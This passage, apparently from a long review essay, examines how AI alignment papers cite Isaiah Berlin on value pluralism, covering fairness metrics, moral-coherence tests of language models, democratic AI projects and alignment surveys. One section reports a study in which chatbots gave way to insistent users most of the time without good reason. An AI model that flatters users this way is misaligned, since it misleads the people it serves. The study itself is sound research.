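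This is a good summary. "Sometimes" is consistent with the correction that Berlin sent to Parekh. The contrast with relativism and absolutism closely follows the 1998 extract that Dai and Xiao cite for Berlin, although they cite a paper on political neutrality in AI for the contrast. The extract is a poorer source for incompatibility, because in it Berlin rejects the belief in "a single harmony of truths" but says little about values that exclude one another. *The Pursuit of the Ideal* would have supported the point directly.

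Dai and Xiao's subject is the set of measures that developers use to check whether an AI system is fair, private or accurate. Some of these measures contradict one another, and a formula that they quote shows why:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the town has its curfew and a program predicts which residents will break it. In the formula, p is the share of residents who break it, PPV is the share of the program's warnings that are right, FNR is the share of offenders it misses, and FPR is the share of innocent residents it flags. Half the residents break the curfew in the north of the town, and a fifth do in the south. In both districts, 80% of the warnings are right and the program misses 20% of offenders. The formula then gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, in the north and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, in the south, so an innocent northerner is four times as likely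 to be flagged. PPV, FNR and FPR can all be equal across the districts only if the predictions are perfect or the districts offend at the same rate.

Dai and Xiao want developers to satisfy all such conflicting measures approximately instead of choosing one. They cite a study of 18 real datasets in which small tolerances left plenty of models that were roughly fair by every measure. One of their reasons is that each measure represents how some person or group understands fairness, so dropping one leaves somebody out. They support this with psychological research on cultural differences in ideas of justice. But that research does not show that any particular group holds the view behind any particular measure, and this reason for keeping the measures requires only that people disagree.

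Dai and Xiao's mathematics is closer to Berlin than the use they make of it. The residents of the unanimous town could all want warnings to be equally reliable in both districts, offenders to be equally likely to escape notice, and innocent people to be equally safe from suspicion, and they would still have to give something up. Dai and Xiao also do not celebrate the conflict, and they call human values "(unfortunately) inconsistent" in a section heading. But the conflict is of the milder kind, because it would disappear if the two districts offended at the same rate, much as money would end the dilemma of the student who wants to be both a doctor and an athlete.

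The verdict on *Embracing Contradiction* is "accurate but unused". Applying Berlin's view that values are objective would add a step to the paper's recommendations. Before keeping a measure, developers would ask whether other people can see the point of it, and they could drop one that nobody could defend. Under the paper's current argument, they would have to keep a thoughtless measure if it had supporters. The paper's other two reasons, that several measures capture more of a concept than one can and that training on conflicting objectives helps models cope with new data, do not involve Berlin.

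Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put the ambiguous claim more briefly in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*: "Under value pluralism there is no correct target". They do not cite Berlin for that either. After describing the diverse and sometimes irreconcilable perspectives that AI systems meet in use, they write that some philosophers hold this plurality to be "a precondition of ethics itself", citing Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* and Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*.

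Arendt used "plurality" to mean the fact that many distinct people share the earth, which she treated as the condition of political life. Berlin instead argued in the lecture that if human ends could never conflict, the agony of choosing would vanish, and freedom to choose would lose its central importance. For him, the plurality of ends explains why liberty matters so much. He did not say that ethics requires plural ends. A utilitarian who thinks happiness is the only good has an ethics, though one Berlin considered mistaken.

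The best defence of the sentence is that Berlin says his own subject, political theory, depends on disagreement about ends, and he counts political theory as a branch of moral philosophy. That makes disagreement a precondition of one branch of ethics, but a precondition of "ethics itself" is a much broader claim. The residents of the unanimous town still face a moral question about the curfew, even though they all agree. The verdict is "misattributed", though the sentence exaggerates Berlin's view rather than reversing it, and the mistake has no effect on the research.

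Libert and colleagues test whether a model's moral verdicts are coherent enough for anyone to align them with anything. They placed nine language models in three invented dilemmas. In one, an AI agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak while its instructions tell it to wait for legal review. They reworded each dilemma five ways and raised the stakes through five levels, which came to 10,500 trials per model. A model did well if its verdicts

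- stayed the same when only the wording changed;
- moved in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rose;
- were predictable from one run to the next;
- followed the option that everyone concerned preferred and the relevant authority allowed, where there was one.

On a combined scale from 0 to 1, no model averaged above 0.75. In one case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. Three dilemmas are too few to rank the models, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that one test with one wording can be badly misleading.

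By design, the scores do not depend on which verdict is right. When a customer asked a financial company's agent about its data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 mostly followed an instruction to withhold them. They scored 0.81 and 0.80. A system working for the destroyers of blue could score perfectly. This is no objection to the results, because Libert and colleagues call their conditions a floor for alignment, not a target. But they justify leaving moral content out of the floor by saying that targets legitimately differ between deployments. If human beings share a moral core, as Berlin believed, every legitimate target includes it, so the floor should include some moral content too.

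The measure of predictability shows another difference. At each level of stakes, it scores a model 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the rate at which the model takes the action, and it averages these scores across levels. A model that always makes the same choice scores 1, and a model that acts half the time scores 0. Libert and colleagues designed each dilemma to have two defensible answers. If those answers are incomparable, like the violinist's two job offers, neither choice is a mistake, and Berlin's pluralism does not require an agent to choose the same way every time. People who rely on the agent have good reason to want it to be predictable, but that is because they need to trust it, not because of the nature of the values.

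In another part of the design, Libert and colleagues respect incommensurability but cite Elizabeth Anderson rather than Berlin. They raise the stakes along one dimension at a time, such as the harm from the leak, so that the scoring doesn't require an exchange rate between different values.

### Values with a history

Some AI researchers think values are products of history, which seems to leave little room for objectivity. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, describe fairness, liberty and other values as "social objects". A child learns what fairness means from many uses of the word, some of them contradictory, and then adds another use by saying "That's unfair!" On this theory, values exist only insofar as they have such a social history. Pock and colleagues credit that premise to Friedrich Nietzsche and Max Scheler.

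From this they infer that "a unitary conception of value is unattainable", and they cite Berlin for that inference. Value pluralism, they write, "already captures this metaethical maxim". They refer to *Four Essays on Liberty* and to Rawls, though Rawls's point about reasonable disagreement is not a claim about the nature of value. Jared Moore was also the second author of the *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, which appeared a few months later and describes Berlin less accurately, listing him under political pluralism.

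In an appendix, Pock and colleagues explain that "unitary" means roughly coherent, cogent or harmonious. Their maxim fairly states Berlin's case against monism when it is applied to values taken together, but they also apply it to each value separately. They distinguish pluralism "in content", a varied set of values that each have a definite meaning, from pluralism "in concept", in which a value such as fairness has no single coherent meaning. They prefer pluralism in concept, whereas Berlin is closer to pluralism in content. He knew that writers had given liberty some two hundred senses, and he traced how one of them came to be used to excuse despotism. He called the result a "monstrous impersonation" and wanted to keep the senses apart.

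Pock and colleagues argue, on purely theoretical grounds, that a language model trained on an enormous body of text absorbs the whole history of a society's moral disputes. They conclude that such a model is already aligned with human values "in concept" before any further training, and that the usual further training strips moral systems out of it and leaves "the idiosyncratic values of the aligners". Every step of the argument rests on their theory of meaning rather than on the reference to Berlin, so the verdict is "accurate but unused".

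Berlin would have accepted part of this. His account of how sincerity became a value is itself a small social history. But he did not think that having a history makes a value arbitrary, so he would have qualified the conclusion about training. On his view, a company that trains a model not to defend slavery is not imposing an idiosyncratic value. Pock and colleagues also imagine a model that finds nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that, before correcting it, we might read its verdict as a sign of "a socially real system of moral meaning". Berlin could agree that the verdict is intelligible, since it expresses loyalty, but he would add that people can understand a verdict and still reject it.

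Pock and colleagues also need a distinction of this kind. They describe the society from which models learn as unfair and unjust, accept that some alignment is necessary, and say that choosing its direction requires moral argument. If fairness is only the sum of what a society has meant by it, they need to explain how the society as a whole can be unfair. Berlin's common core would give them an answer, but they would have to give up their claim that values exist only through social history.

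### A moral threshold

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, makes objectivity part of the design of a system. He says Berlin held that fundamental values are "all objectively significant" although they often conflict and have no common measure, and that Berlin and his successors consistently rejected relativism. This is the most complete account of Berlin in the four papers, and it is correct. Yaacov's only source for it is *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which ends with Schumpeter's remark about relative validity, so the 1988 address or the 1998 essay would have been a safer choice. He also credits Berlin with recognising a "structure of moral reality". The phrase suggests that values exist apart from human beings, a view Berlin told Parekh he did not hold. In context it probably means only that conflicts between values are real and do not come from ignorance.

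Yaacov proposes a system made of language models that would work through a moral problem at length, partly to train faster models to imitate its decisions. Nobody has built it, and he presents it as a conceptual sketch. In a universal layer, the system would learn a moral threshold from philosophical writing that rejects relativism and from cases in which a respectable principle leads to an indefensible conclusion. For example, a simple utilitarian rule might recommend killing one person to give organs to five. The threshold would keep arbitrary or unjustifiable considerations out of the system's reasoning. In a local layer, the system would learn how a particular community weighs the considerations that remain. A community with little crime might put privacy before security, while one with a lot of crime might accept less privacy. The threshold would still prevent any community from teaching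 the system that undocumented immigrants have no basic rights.

This design depends on objectivity. A method that only recorded disagreement would provide no grounds for excluding the destroyers of blue, whereas Yaacov's threshold would exclude them because they can offer no justification. The verdict is "accurate and used". The threshold is narrower than Berlin's human horizon, which includes Nazi values because people can understand them. It resembles the horizon and the moral core combined, and Berlin needed both to explain why some ways of life that people can understand are still wrong.

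The design departs from Berlin in what it excludes. Yaacov argues that the threshold must exclude refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, because the consequences would be catastrophic. A major ethical tradition supports that refusal, however, and Berlin's lecture recognises an absolute right to refuse to behave inhumanly. Berlin may not have counted this sacrifice as inhuman, but a system that placed every such refusal outside morality would be hard to reconcile with his words.

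The other departure is in how the system decides. Yaacov criticises rival designs for applying weights learned in advance, since careful thought may change what the problem is. His system would keep revising its picture of the situation and look for a solution that satisfies every claim, such as a quiet fan for a hospital patient who wants a breeze when an open window would chill his neighbour. If there were no such solution, it would use its learned weights to choose the action with the strongest total of reasons behind it. He compares judgment in hard cases to a boxing match that ends in "a decision on points". Deciding on points requires a common scale, and Berlin denied that there is one for liberty and security.

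Yaacov does preserve Berlin's idea of loss. Following the philosopher Daniel Statman, he holds that the losing side of a true moral dilemma keeps its force, so the system might owe someone an apology or compensation even after choosing well. In less serious conflicts, he thinks compensation can cancel the loss completely. Berlin would accept this where money can measure the loss, but not where someone has given up liberty for justice.

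The threshold also requires someone to choose the books. Yaacov would include philosophical works that reject relativism, and leaves the rest of the selection to further study. Kant, Bentham and Berlin all qualify, but they disagree about whether lying is ever permissible, whether happiness is the only good, and whether any principle holds without exception. A system trained on all three would learn that some moral views are mistaken, but would still need a way to tell which ones.

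## Deliberation and democratic AI

Yaacov's system would need someone to choose the books from which it learns right and wrong. Several research groups have proposed that the public should make such choices by voting, answering surveys or joining organised discussions. Berlin would be a natural authority for this work because he wrote about what majorities may do to individuals. The three main papers do not cite him, but two 2026 papers on related problems do.

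### Three projects that do without Berlin

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried to get an AI system to design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. In each round of their online game, one of four players, the head player, receives ten coins, and the other three receive equal amounts of between two and ten. Each player keeps some coins and puts the rest into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a referee shares it out. People played ten rounds under each of two referees and then voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

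Koster and colleagues took three of the sharing rules from political philosophy. Suppose that in one round the head player puts in five of his ten coins, and the others, who have two coins each, put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Paid to the head player | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to the coins each put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
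| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of their coins each put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Thoughtful people have defended each of these ideas of fairness. If the players vote for the rule that pays them most, the liberal egalitarian rule beats either of the others by three votes to one. The head player, who put in five coins and got back half of them, can still argue that people should get back at least what they put in, and losing the vote does not weaken his argument.

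Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained another system to win the most votes from these imitation players. Among real players, the resulting rule won 66% of the vote against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. The new rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins.

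The method relies on people's preferences rather than a particular theory of value. The imitation players voted according to how much they received relative to the coins they started with. The best predictor of a real player's vote was the belief that a referee would leave that player better off. Koster and colleagues cite Gabriel on the plurality of views in society, and Rawls, Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin on distributive justice. None of the 41 references in the January 2022 preprint is to Berlin.

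They acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective. One of their experiments shows what happens without such protections. They trained a second rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, and when coins were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57% of voters preferred the original rule. The majority therefore had a reason to treat the minority decently, but only because this minority had coins to withhold.

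In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for principles for an AI model. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow a written list of principles. A representative sample of 1,002 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals on the online platform Polis. The researchers then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

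Polis sorted the participants into two groups by opinion. Huang and colleagues multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each proposal and kept the proposals that scored above roughly 0.72. Suppose the larger group contains two-thirds of the participants. If everyone in that group and 60% of the smaller one support a proposal, it has the support of 87% of all participants, but it scores 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 and is rejected. A proposal supported by 86% of each group scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and is kept.

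The measure is meant to guard against the tyranny of the majority, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is partly right. A minority that forms one of the two groups can block a principle, but it cannot get one adopted against the majority's wishes. A minority too small or scattered to form a group cannot even block one.

Huang and colleagues cite Gabriel for the idea that people may accept the result of a fair procedure even when they dislike the principles it produces. They cite Kenneth Arrow on combining individual preferences, and Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson on deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should weigh reasons together as well as count votes. They do not cite Berlin, although their project ran into the problem of conflicting values that he described. The public's list includes principles that a model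 should be friendly and that it should be truthful. These conflict when a user shows the model a bad novel and hopes for praise, however many people support both. The agreement score could not have revealed this, because it is calculated for one proposal at a time. Huang and colleagues list the problem among their limitations, writing that they left trade-offs between principles "up to the model" and that such choices need much more human care.

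Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, ask how much power such processes should have. They define six levels, which apply to companies and governments alike:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public process advises it.
- **Level 2:** the public's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance.
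- **Level 3:** the decision is binding.
- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically when certain conditions arise.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to use these processes.

*Collective Constitutional AI* arguably reached level 1 on this scale, because Anthropic had not committed to any method for accepting or rejecting the results.

Ovadya and colleagues cite many political thinkers, including Jürgen Habermas, Joshua Cohen and Jean-Jacques Rousseau on what makes power legitimate, Robert Dahl on equality, Philip Pettit on domination, and Hélène Landemore on the good judgment of large groups. They cite John Locke and John Stuart Mill for the objection that people should make their own choices. They do not cite Berlin, even though they mention "tradeoffs between liberty and safety" among the controversial decisions that democratic processes could help with.

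### Who governs, and how far

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin separates the question "Who governs me?" from the question "How far does government interfere with me?" He saw no necessary connection between the answers. A democracy can take away liberties that its citizens would have had under another system, and a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of freedom. In a footnote, he suggests that minorities and original thinkers may have felt less pressure in the Prussia of Frederick the Great than in many democracies. Following Mill and Constant, he warned that transferring unlimited power from a king to the people leaves individuals just as exposed to it.

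Berlin accepted that self-government usually protects civil liberties better than other systems do, and thought the wish to take part in governing one's own life could be as deep as the wish to be left alone. But he regarded them as different wishes, so satisfying one need not satisfy the other.

Ovadya and colleagues' levels measure only who governs. Suppose a company at level 0 lets every adult user decide how blunt or explicit a chatbot should be. The company then gives a citizens' assembly binding power over this setting, and the assembly votes for one strict option for everybody. The company is now at level 3, and its users have less liberty than before. The assembly may have had good reasons, such as protecting children, but the company's higher level is not evidence that it did.

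Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions should be democratic, and say that individuals would ideally make most decisions for themselves. They make exceptions for decisions that affect society as a whole or place significant burdens on others, and for cases in which people's actual choices differ greatly from those they would make on reflection. Berlin would have worried about the last exception, since his lecture attacks rulers who claim to act for people's wiser selves. An assembly is safer than a ruler in this respect because ordinary people do the reflecting and can report what they conclude, but the decision of a few hundred people may bind millions who have not reflected on it.

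A perfectly fair vote on the curfew can still leave residents less free. After a week of open debate, 600 residents vote to close the streets from ten at night until six in the morning, and 400 vote against. Everyone had an equal say and the count was honest, so the council knows what to do, and the losing side has a good reason to comply. But every resident, including the 600 who voted for the curfew, has lost eight hours of free movement a night.

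The tally does not measure this loss. If the vote had been 950 to 50, each resident would still have lost eight hours. If the town had voted 600 to 400 for a curfew from midnight to four, the tally would have been the same but the loss half as long. Rejecting the curfew would also have meant a loss, because the attacks it would have prevented would have taken place. From the result alone, an AI system could learn which option won but not what the town gave up. Berlin could therefore agree that liberty and safety are a proper subject for a vote but deny that the vote removes the trade-off between them.

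### Keeping conflict visible

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, focus on single conversations. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a system could express a wide range of opinions overall while telling each user only what they already think. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the three kinds of pluralism in the *Roadmap* miss this because they are properties of a whole set of answers, and each user sees only a few.

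In support, they write that Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls "converge on a thin but durable normative commitment". They take this commitment to be that deliberation should make genuine conflicts of value visible, not smooth them over, and that the conditions of deliberation matter as much as its outcomes. They cite Berlin's lecture without a page number.

The first part is a fair extension of Berlin's objection to calling a restriction of liberty a higher liberty. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply his general point about honest description to deliberation. Citing Williams alongside Berlin is suitable, since the two wrote a joint article in 1994.

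The second part is not in Berlin's lecture. It is closer to the views of deliberative democrats such as Habermas and Cohen, whom Ovadya and colleagues cite. Berlin's separation of his two questions suggests a different emphasis, because on his view people can deliberate under excellent conditions and still vote to oppress somebody.

Rawls fits the second part better than the first. In *Political Liberalism*, he asks citizens arguing about the basic terms of their constitution to offer reasons that others could reasonably accept. They may appeal to their religious or philosophical beliefs, provided they also give such public reasons in due course. Unlike Berlin, Rawls was concerned with how people could share institutions despite disagreeing, so he had no need to bring their deepest conflicts into every political argument. The three philosophers do agree that conflicts over values will last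 and that nobody should expect reason to abolish them, but Vishwarupe and colleagues claim more than this.

They also describe pluralism as "how disagreement is handled between interlocutors who hold different views". They attribute this view to the same three thinkers, including Berlin, but he told Richardson that the real problem lay in conflicts among shared values or within one person. The verdict is "misattributed" because the passage credits him with a theory of deliberation he did not hold. The mistake is only partial, since he would have welcomed the demand not to hide conflict.

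Vishwarupe and colleagues take their method from elsewhere, mainly from Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation and Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from use. They test what a model does when a user makes a claim and then insists on agreement without offering any new evidence. Each reply receives a score:

score = S × G × R

S is 1 if the model acknowledges in its reply that its perspective is partial or its knowledge limited, and 0 if not. G is 1 if the model points out a tension between the user's view and other reasonable views or the evidence. R is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or changes it for a good new reason, 0 if it simply gives in, and a value in between in mixed cases. The score is the product of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

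In 198 such conversations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the insistent user's view 73% of the time and had an average score of 0.21. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested on 100 of them, moved 81% of the time and averaged 0.14. Human coders judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position had a principled basis. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this rate an upper bound, but the true share could be higher, because the coders had to record a surrender whenever the basis was unclear. The researchers wrote the conversations themselves and describe the study as an illustration.

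One invented user calls compulsory voting authoritarianism in disguise and demands agreement. Berlin would see a real conflict here, because making people vote takes away some of their liberty even if the gain for self-government is worth it. A reply that explained this would earn credit for G, but so would one that only named the opposing view without saying what either side values. The credit therefore depends only on acknowledging disagreement, and the scoring would be the same if the paper left Berlin out.

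The test also includes many cases with no deep conflict of values. Only a third of the users' claims are contested; another third are broadly correct and the rest broadly incorrect. One user says that vaccines cause autism. If a model firmly refuses to agree and cites the evidence, but does not describe its view as partial or admit any limit to its knowledge, S is 0 and so is the score. Berlin's pluralism does not support this, because he thought that there were many genuine values, not that every question of fact has several reasonable answers.

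### Incompatible goods and contested categories

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, summarizes Berlin in one sentence, saying that human goods "may be real and legitimate while remaining incompatible". This is accurate, since it combines Berlin's claims that values are objective and that some are incompatible, and "may" leaves room for compatible goods. Mushkani then turns to Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang on incommensurable and incomparable values, and observes that machine learning often still needs a common measure, in the form of labels, rankings or scores.

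Mushkani's main argument is that AI systems do more than weigh values, because their designers also decide which categories the systems use. A program that rates streets from photographs must treat "safe" or "inclusive" as something a camera can record, although for residents the word may involve memories, neighbours or whether the police stop them. He calls it "ontological flattening" when designers fix a contested meaning as a technical category, discard the disagreement about it, and give the people affected no means of changing it. He concludes that those people need a say over the categories and procedures as well as the outputs.

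Mushkani takes the premise about goods from Berlin, and the step from goods to categories from research on science and technology. That research includes Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's work on classification, Annemarie Mol's on how different medical practices treat the same object, and Donna Haraway's on how people's knowledge depends on their position. He credits this research for the step, so he does not misattribute it to Berlin.

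Berlin's thesis would not have been enough to justify the step either, because values can conflict even when everyone defines them the same way. Conversely, residents who cared only about security could still disagree about whether it includes feeling safe or only being safe.

Berlin's thesis does bear on one of Mushkani's three cases. In a project on public spaces, people from 30 community organisations helped produce 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The researchers reduced these judgments to simple preferences by majority vote and used them to train an image generator. Evaluators chose the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many of their comparisons were neutral. Mushkani notes that a neutral answer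 may mean that the picture shows too little, or that the person sees a balanced trade-off. Someone who finds one square safer and another more inviting may be torn between them, like the violinist with her two job offers.

Mushkani suggests training the model on each criterion separately and reporting the neutral answers, which would preserve a conflict between safety and invitingness even if every participant agreed about it. He suggests this for only one case. His main proposal is a checklist for examining AI projects at every stage, though he has not yet tested whether it improves decisions. Its five questions are whether affected people can contest the categories, whether several kinds of knowledge count as evidence, whether participants have power or only a voice, whether reports preserve disagreement, and whether anyone remains responsible after release. All five would be worth asking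 even if values never conflicted and people disagreed only about how to describe a street, so the verdict is "accurate but unused".

Berlin would also have had a reservation about letting people revise categories, because he objected to relabelling that hides a loss of liberty. If the residents redefined "liberty" as freedom from the fear of attack, the curfew would count as increasing their liberty, and the record would no longer show the loss. Mushkani wants project records to keep rejected alternatives, which would help if somebody had objected to the new definition.

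The same gap appears in his account of how institutions should decide. He recommends "provisional consensus", meaning decisions made for public reasons, with dissent recorded and a way to revise them later. In the curfew vote, this would preserve the objections of the 400. The 600 also gave up their evenings, but they did not dissent, so the council would have to ask them separately what they had lost.

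Mushkani comes closest to Berlin's remarks on democracy when he sets limits to pluralism. He wants institutions to exclude outlooks that deny other people equal standing or would strip them of legal rights, and to do so through public procedures that respect rights and allow appeals. Berlin also wanted limits that no majority could cross, but he did not think they came from procedures. He wrote of rules, such as the rule against torture, so widely accepted that it would be absurd to suppose a court or sovereign body could abolish them by some formal process. The two positions may exclude much the same things in practice, but they differ if an appeal succeeds and the institution, having followed every step correctly, decides that some people have fewer rights than others. Mushkani could object that the result fails to respect rights, but he would then be relying on a standard that the procedure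 did not create.

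## How common the weaker reading is and whether it matters

Most researchers who try to align AI with human values do not explain what they think a value is. The best count comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart of Google Research and five colleagues. They started with four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and sorted these by citation count. They discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

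They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. Yet 90% treat values as measurable, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% name no particular group whose values a system should follow. Berlin's thesis never comes up in this kind of method, because the data record which answer a rater picked but not what she weighed in choosing it.

The readers found it much harder to judge whether a paper assumes monism or pluralism. Two readers of the same paper gave the same answer 54% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.22, compared with 0.54 on whether a paper treats values as measurable. Any percentage of "monist" papers would therefore depend heavily on who read them. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the 15 figures in their table average 70%. They may have calculated the higher number after discussing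 their disagreements.

Their definitions may explain some of the trouble. In the list of questions, pluralism means that value has multiple dimensions that cannot be reduced to one, which Berlin would accept. In justifying the question, however, they add that pluralism "recognizes that values are culturally relative and fundamentally vary across societies". Berlin rejected relativism, and the second definition does not follow from the first, since every society could share the same handful of irreducible values. The two definitions also classify papers differently. Many of the 94 papers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, whoever is using them. A reader using the first definition could call such a paper pluralist because it names three values, while a reader using the second could call it monist because it applies the same three to everyone.

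The survey comes very close to Berlin when it discusses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who lists a fixed set of basic values that people everywhere hold. The survey calls his theory "ultimately monistic" because it resolves conflicts through a hierarchy of importance. Berlin and Bernard Williams made the same distinction in 1994, when they said that pluralism rules out a fixed order of priority as well as a common currency for comparing values. Smart and colleagues make it without drawing on them, and their references don't include Berlin, Rawls or Larmore.

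The sample's four starting papers all deal with learning from human judgments, so the high figure for preferences comes partly from how the papers were selected. The collection stops in 2024, the year the *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* appeared, so it misses most of the research that followed. Smart and colleagues do not claim the sample is complete. They also did not count references to philosophers, so their survey cannot show how often alignment researchers cite Berlin or get him wrong.

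A second survey, using a different method, found similar vagueness. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and narrowed them to 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways. When annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a system to, the most common label was "underspecified". Researchers rarely justified their design choices with theory, even though the survey counted any named framework, social science concept or reasoned argument about the people concerned as theory. Dönmez and Falenska closely read every paper on values, morals and culture but only a selection of the others, so "rarely" is their judgment, not a percentage.

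### "Pluralism" as a word for differences between people

Researchers who do write about pluralism often use the word to mean that people differ. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as an attempt to model "value pluralism itself", then explains the task as navigating among conflicting sets of values "held by different principals", meaning the people or organisations an AI system acts for. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) traces many political conflicts to people who use the same words, such as "justice", but connect them to different pictures of the world. On either account, if all the residents of a town agreed about the curfew, there would be no conflict to explain.

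Some papers also adopt the philosophers' vocabulary. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses "Value Monism" for the assumption that all human beings share one set of preferences, which a single reward model can capture. But a set of values that everyone shares can contain more than one value. The paper also says that pluralistic alignment recognises "the inherent incommensurability of human values", and defines pluralistic alignment as the capacity to represent and navigate several conflicting value systems. But value systems can conflict without any incommensurability. For example, two people who care only about happiness may disagree about whether animals' happiness counts, even though each of them measures everything on one scale.

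The October 2026 survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes this usage precise. It combines the *Roadmap*'s three objectives (Overton, steerable and distributional) with three kinds of reference group: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. A researcher who claims that a model is pluralistic must say which of the nine combinations she means. For example, if she means distributional pluralism for a country, the model has to give each answer as often as people in that country did. This improves on a vague appeal to diversity because researchers can test the claim. The survey treats adapting a model to one individual as a neighbouring topic, so none of the nine combinations is designed for a conflict inside one person.

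One exception is *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which infers values from clinical decisions and starts from the idea that several irreducible values can lead to different and equally defensible decisions. It finds pluralism both in the value conflicts within a medical case and in the different ways reasonable doctors resolve them. Berlin's subject is the first, and most pluralistic alignment research studies the second.

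### How the citation travels

Mark Pock, Andre Ye and Jared Moore cited Berlin and Rawls together for value pluralism in 2023. Ye and Moore later wrote the *Roadmap* with ten others, and it cites the same pair for political pluralism instead.

Within months the citation had lost more of its detail. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which like much of the *Roadmap* came from the University of Washington, refers to "the concept of pluralism" and cites Berlin, Nagel and Wright. These are one name from each of the *Roadmap*'s three separate lists, which covered different concepts: political pluralism, pluralism about values and pluralism about truth. A pluralist about truth holds that statements on different subjects, such as mathematics and comedy, can be true in different ways, but could still think that happiness is the only good. The verdict is "name only", because the passage attributes nothing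 definite to Berlin.

| Paper | Cited with Berlin | In support of |
|---|---|---|
| Pock and colleagues, 2023 | Rawls | Value pluralism |
| Sorensen and colleagues, *Roadmap*, 2024 | Tocqueville, Rawls | Political pluralism |
| *Modular Pluralism*, 2024 | Nagel, Wright | "The concept of pluralism" |
| Dai and Xiao, 2025 | Nobody | Values that sometimes cannot be reconciled |
| Yaacov, 2025 | Strawson, Larmore and others | Influential formulations of pluralism |
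| Spizzirri, 2025 | Nobody | Values with no common measure |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues, 2026 | Williams, Rawls | Keeping value conflict visible |
| Mushkani, 2026 | Nobody (Anderson and Chang follow in the next sentence) | Goods that are real but incompatible |
| Libert and colleagues, 2026 | Arendt | Plurality as a precondition of ethics |

None of the seven papers after the *Roadmap* repeats its trio of Tocqueville, Berlin and Rawls. *Modular Pluralism* clearly takes its names from the *Roadmap*. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss the *Roadmap* and, like it, cite Rawls from 1996, so they may have taken the pairing of Berlin and Rawls from it, but they add Williams and attribute something quite different to all three thinkers. The other five papers seem to have found Berlin elsewhere, and four of them report him correctly. These nine papers cannot show what share of alignment research misreads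 Berlin, because all of them cite him and most alignment papers may never mention him.

The *Roadmap*'s definitions have spread much more widely than its reference to Berlin. The October 2026 survey builds on Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, and both Libert and colleagues and the paper on doctors' priorities adopt them. None of the three definitions depends on Berlin's work, so researchers can take up the weaker reading without seeing his name. A more careful footnote in 2024 would probably not have changed this.

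### Is disagreement enough?

A designer could accept all of this and still prefer to build on disagreement, for Rawls's reason. He attributed lasting disagreement to the "burdens of judgment", the ordinary difficulties that lead careful thinkers to different conclusions. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), he also thought citizens have a "duty of civility" to justify their use of political power over one another by a shared conception of justice, not by their own creeds.

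Berlin's thesis is not part of any such shared conception, as Larmore saw, and Gabriel's warning against building AI on a single moral doctrine applies to Berlin's doctrine as much as to Kant's. If a company trained its assistant to tell users, whenever they faced a hard choice, that some human goods can never be reconciled, it would be teaching a disputed philosophy to millions of people who had asked about something else.

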